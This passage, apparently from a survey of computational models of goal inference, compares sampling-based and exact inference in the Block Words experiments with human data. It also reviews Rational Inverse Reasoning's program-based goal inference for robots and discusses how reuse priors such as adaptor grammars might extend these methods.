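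The sampling model matched people somewhat better than exact inference did, scoring between 0.33 and 0.36 compared with 0.31. The proposals alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two randomly chosen halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the sampling model is still some way from matching people. For a single pair of distributions, a score of 0.35 means they share 52% of their probability, and 0.31 means they share 47%.

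Part of the sampling model's lead may come from how the models were fitted. The researchers tuned the planning model to resemble people under exact inference, then separately chose the sampling settings that resembled people best. The lead also depends on how the sampling model chooses which partial word to complete. With two simpler methods, it scored between 0.29 and 0.33, about the same as exact inference.

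The pattern of people's errors is better evidence. In the "chump" scenario, the letters also suggested "jump" and "hump", and most participants did not think of "chump" until the last step. Exact inference gave the word a noticeable probability earlier, because it considers every word from the start. The sampling model with N = 2 missed it, as people did. In another scenario, early moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the sampling model kept these guesses too long. An observer who can consider only a few goals at a time would make both errors.

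The researchers left out 36 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses, and another 139 because they only added guesses and never removed any. They concluded that these participants had not followed the instructions. Some may have been slow to give up an idea. If so, leaving them out would make people seem quicker to discard goals that no longer fit than they really are.

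The largest set of candidates contained 807 words, and the prior gave zero probability to anything outside its dictionary. The experiment therefore shows how an observer can search a large known set without considering every word in it. Neither the sampling model nor exact inference could have inferred the goal of an agent spelling a surname missing from the dictionary.

### Programs as explanations

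In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) searched an infinite space of goals. Each goal is a Python program that takes a description of a scene and returns a task for a robot's planner. The task can require certain conditions, put subtasks in order, and impose constraints while the robot carries them out. For example, one program encodes "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" and works with any number of utensils.

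A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text, proposes a set of programs from one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would be if the program were the demonstrator's goal. The score has three parts. The first compares the demonstrator's strategy with other strategies that would have achieved the same goal. The second measures how efficiently the demonstrator carried out the chosen strategy. The third is higher for programs that rule out most of the other things the demonstrator might have done. The vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs, and after several rounds the method keeps the highest-scoring program.

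Suppose a demonstrator puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright. If only 2% of efficient ways to move the mug keep it upright, the demonstration is about 50 times as probable under a program that requires this as under one that doesn't. Three such demonstrations are together about 125,000 times as probable.

But a program is also rewarded for fitting coincidences. If the mug also ended up in the left half of the coaster each time, a program that required this would gain a factor of 2 per demonstration, or 8 over three demonstrations. With enough possible constraints, some will fit all three by chance. A prior that favours short programs would penalise these extra constraints, but it is optional in this method.

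Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, 25 about arranging objects and ten that also involved rules such as "if there is a triangle, move the circles". They compared it with a version in which the vision-language model revised its own programs without scores from the planner. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in a new scene:

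| Tasks | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Arranging, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With added rules, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The planner's scores helped most when there were three demonstrations to compare, as we would expect if the scores provide evidence about the goal. On a real robot arm, the full method found the correct program for three of four tasks, and the versions without planner scores found none. With three demonstrations, the inferred programs produced the right behaviour in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. The 75% success rate in finding programs comes from 12 trials on only four tasks, and the method succeeded on the same three tasks each time.

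The method assumes that all the demonstrations share one program, so the number of goals in use is fixed even though the space of possible goals is open. To explain two people with different aims, it would need a single program that covered both. Unlike the Block Words model, it does not correct for how likely the vision-language model is to propose each program, so its scores are not a proper posterior.

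### What a reuse prior would add

Zandonati and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot update the prior with data, because it comes from a large ready-made model. A fragment grammar over programs would allow this. After a few tasks in which objects had to stay upright, the grammar would store that constraint with a slot for the object, and a new program could reuse it in a single step. A requirement to use the left half of the coaster would still have to be built from scratch. The prior would then favour constraints that had mattered before over equally long ones that fit the data only by coincidence.

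In Block Words, each scenario was separate and the prior came from word frequencies. If one agent spelled several words, an adaptor grammar could learn that agent's habits. After "walking" and "jumping", it would give "talking" more probability than a fixed prior does. The grammar could also use stored parts such as "-ing" to propose goals, so the observer would consider "talking" sooner. A restaurant rule over programs or words would let the observer infer whether two demonstrations share a goal.

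The combination would make inference harder because the grammar's contents depend on the goals the observer inferred earlier, and those are uncertain. An observer with two plausible guesses about the first word would need two versions of the grammar, and the number of versions would multiply with each new word. A sampler could keep only a few versions, but then an early mistake could affect all later inferences.

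There appears to be no published test of a reuse prior over goals inferred from behaviour, but two papers study reuse in programs that people learn. *Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (2024) uses an adaptor grammar to store programs after each task, which makes them more probable in later tasks and speeds up the search. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) adds a second library, so that one holds general patterns and the other holds recent ones. In goal inference, the general library could represent a person's lasting habits and the recent one the job at hand.

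*GRACE* (2025) comes closer, because it infers reward functions from demonstrations and writes them as code. A language model revises the code over many generations, and later reward functions reuse functions from earlier ones. This reuse emerges from the search, with no parameter like α to control it and no probability for building something new. GOOD, a method that *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses as a baseline, keeps a list of goals in ordinary language. After each turn of a conversation, a language model plays the user as if the user had each goal on the list. GOOD uses the resulting likelihoods to update the goals' probabilities, then adds some goals and removes others.

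A direct test could have participants watch someone make several hot drinks with milk, then reach for the coffee for the first time, and predict what the person will add. A Dirichlet process with a fixed H predicts no preference for milk over lemon, while both grammars predict a preference for milk that grows with the number of different drinks made with it. Showing the person make the same drink many times instead would test whether participants count distinct drinks, as the adaptor grammar does, or every cup.
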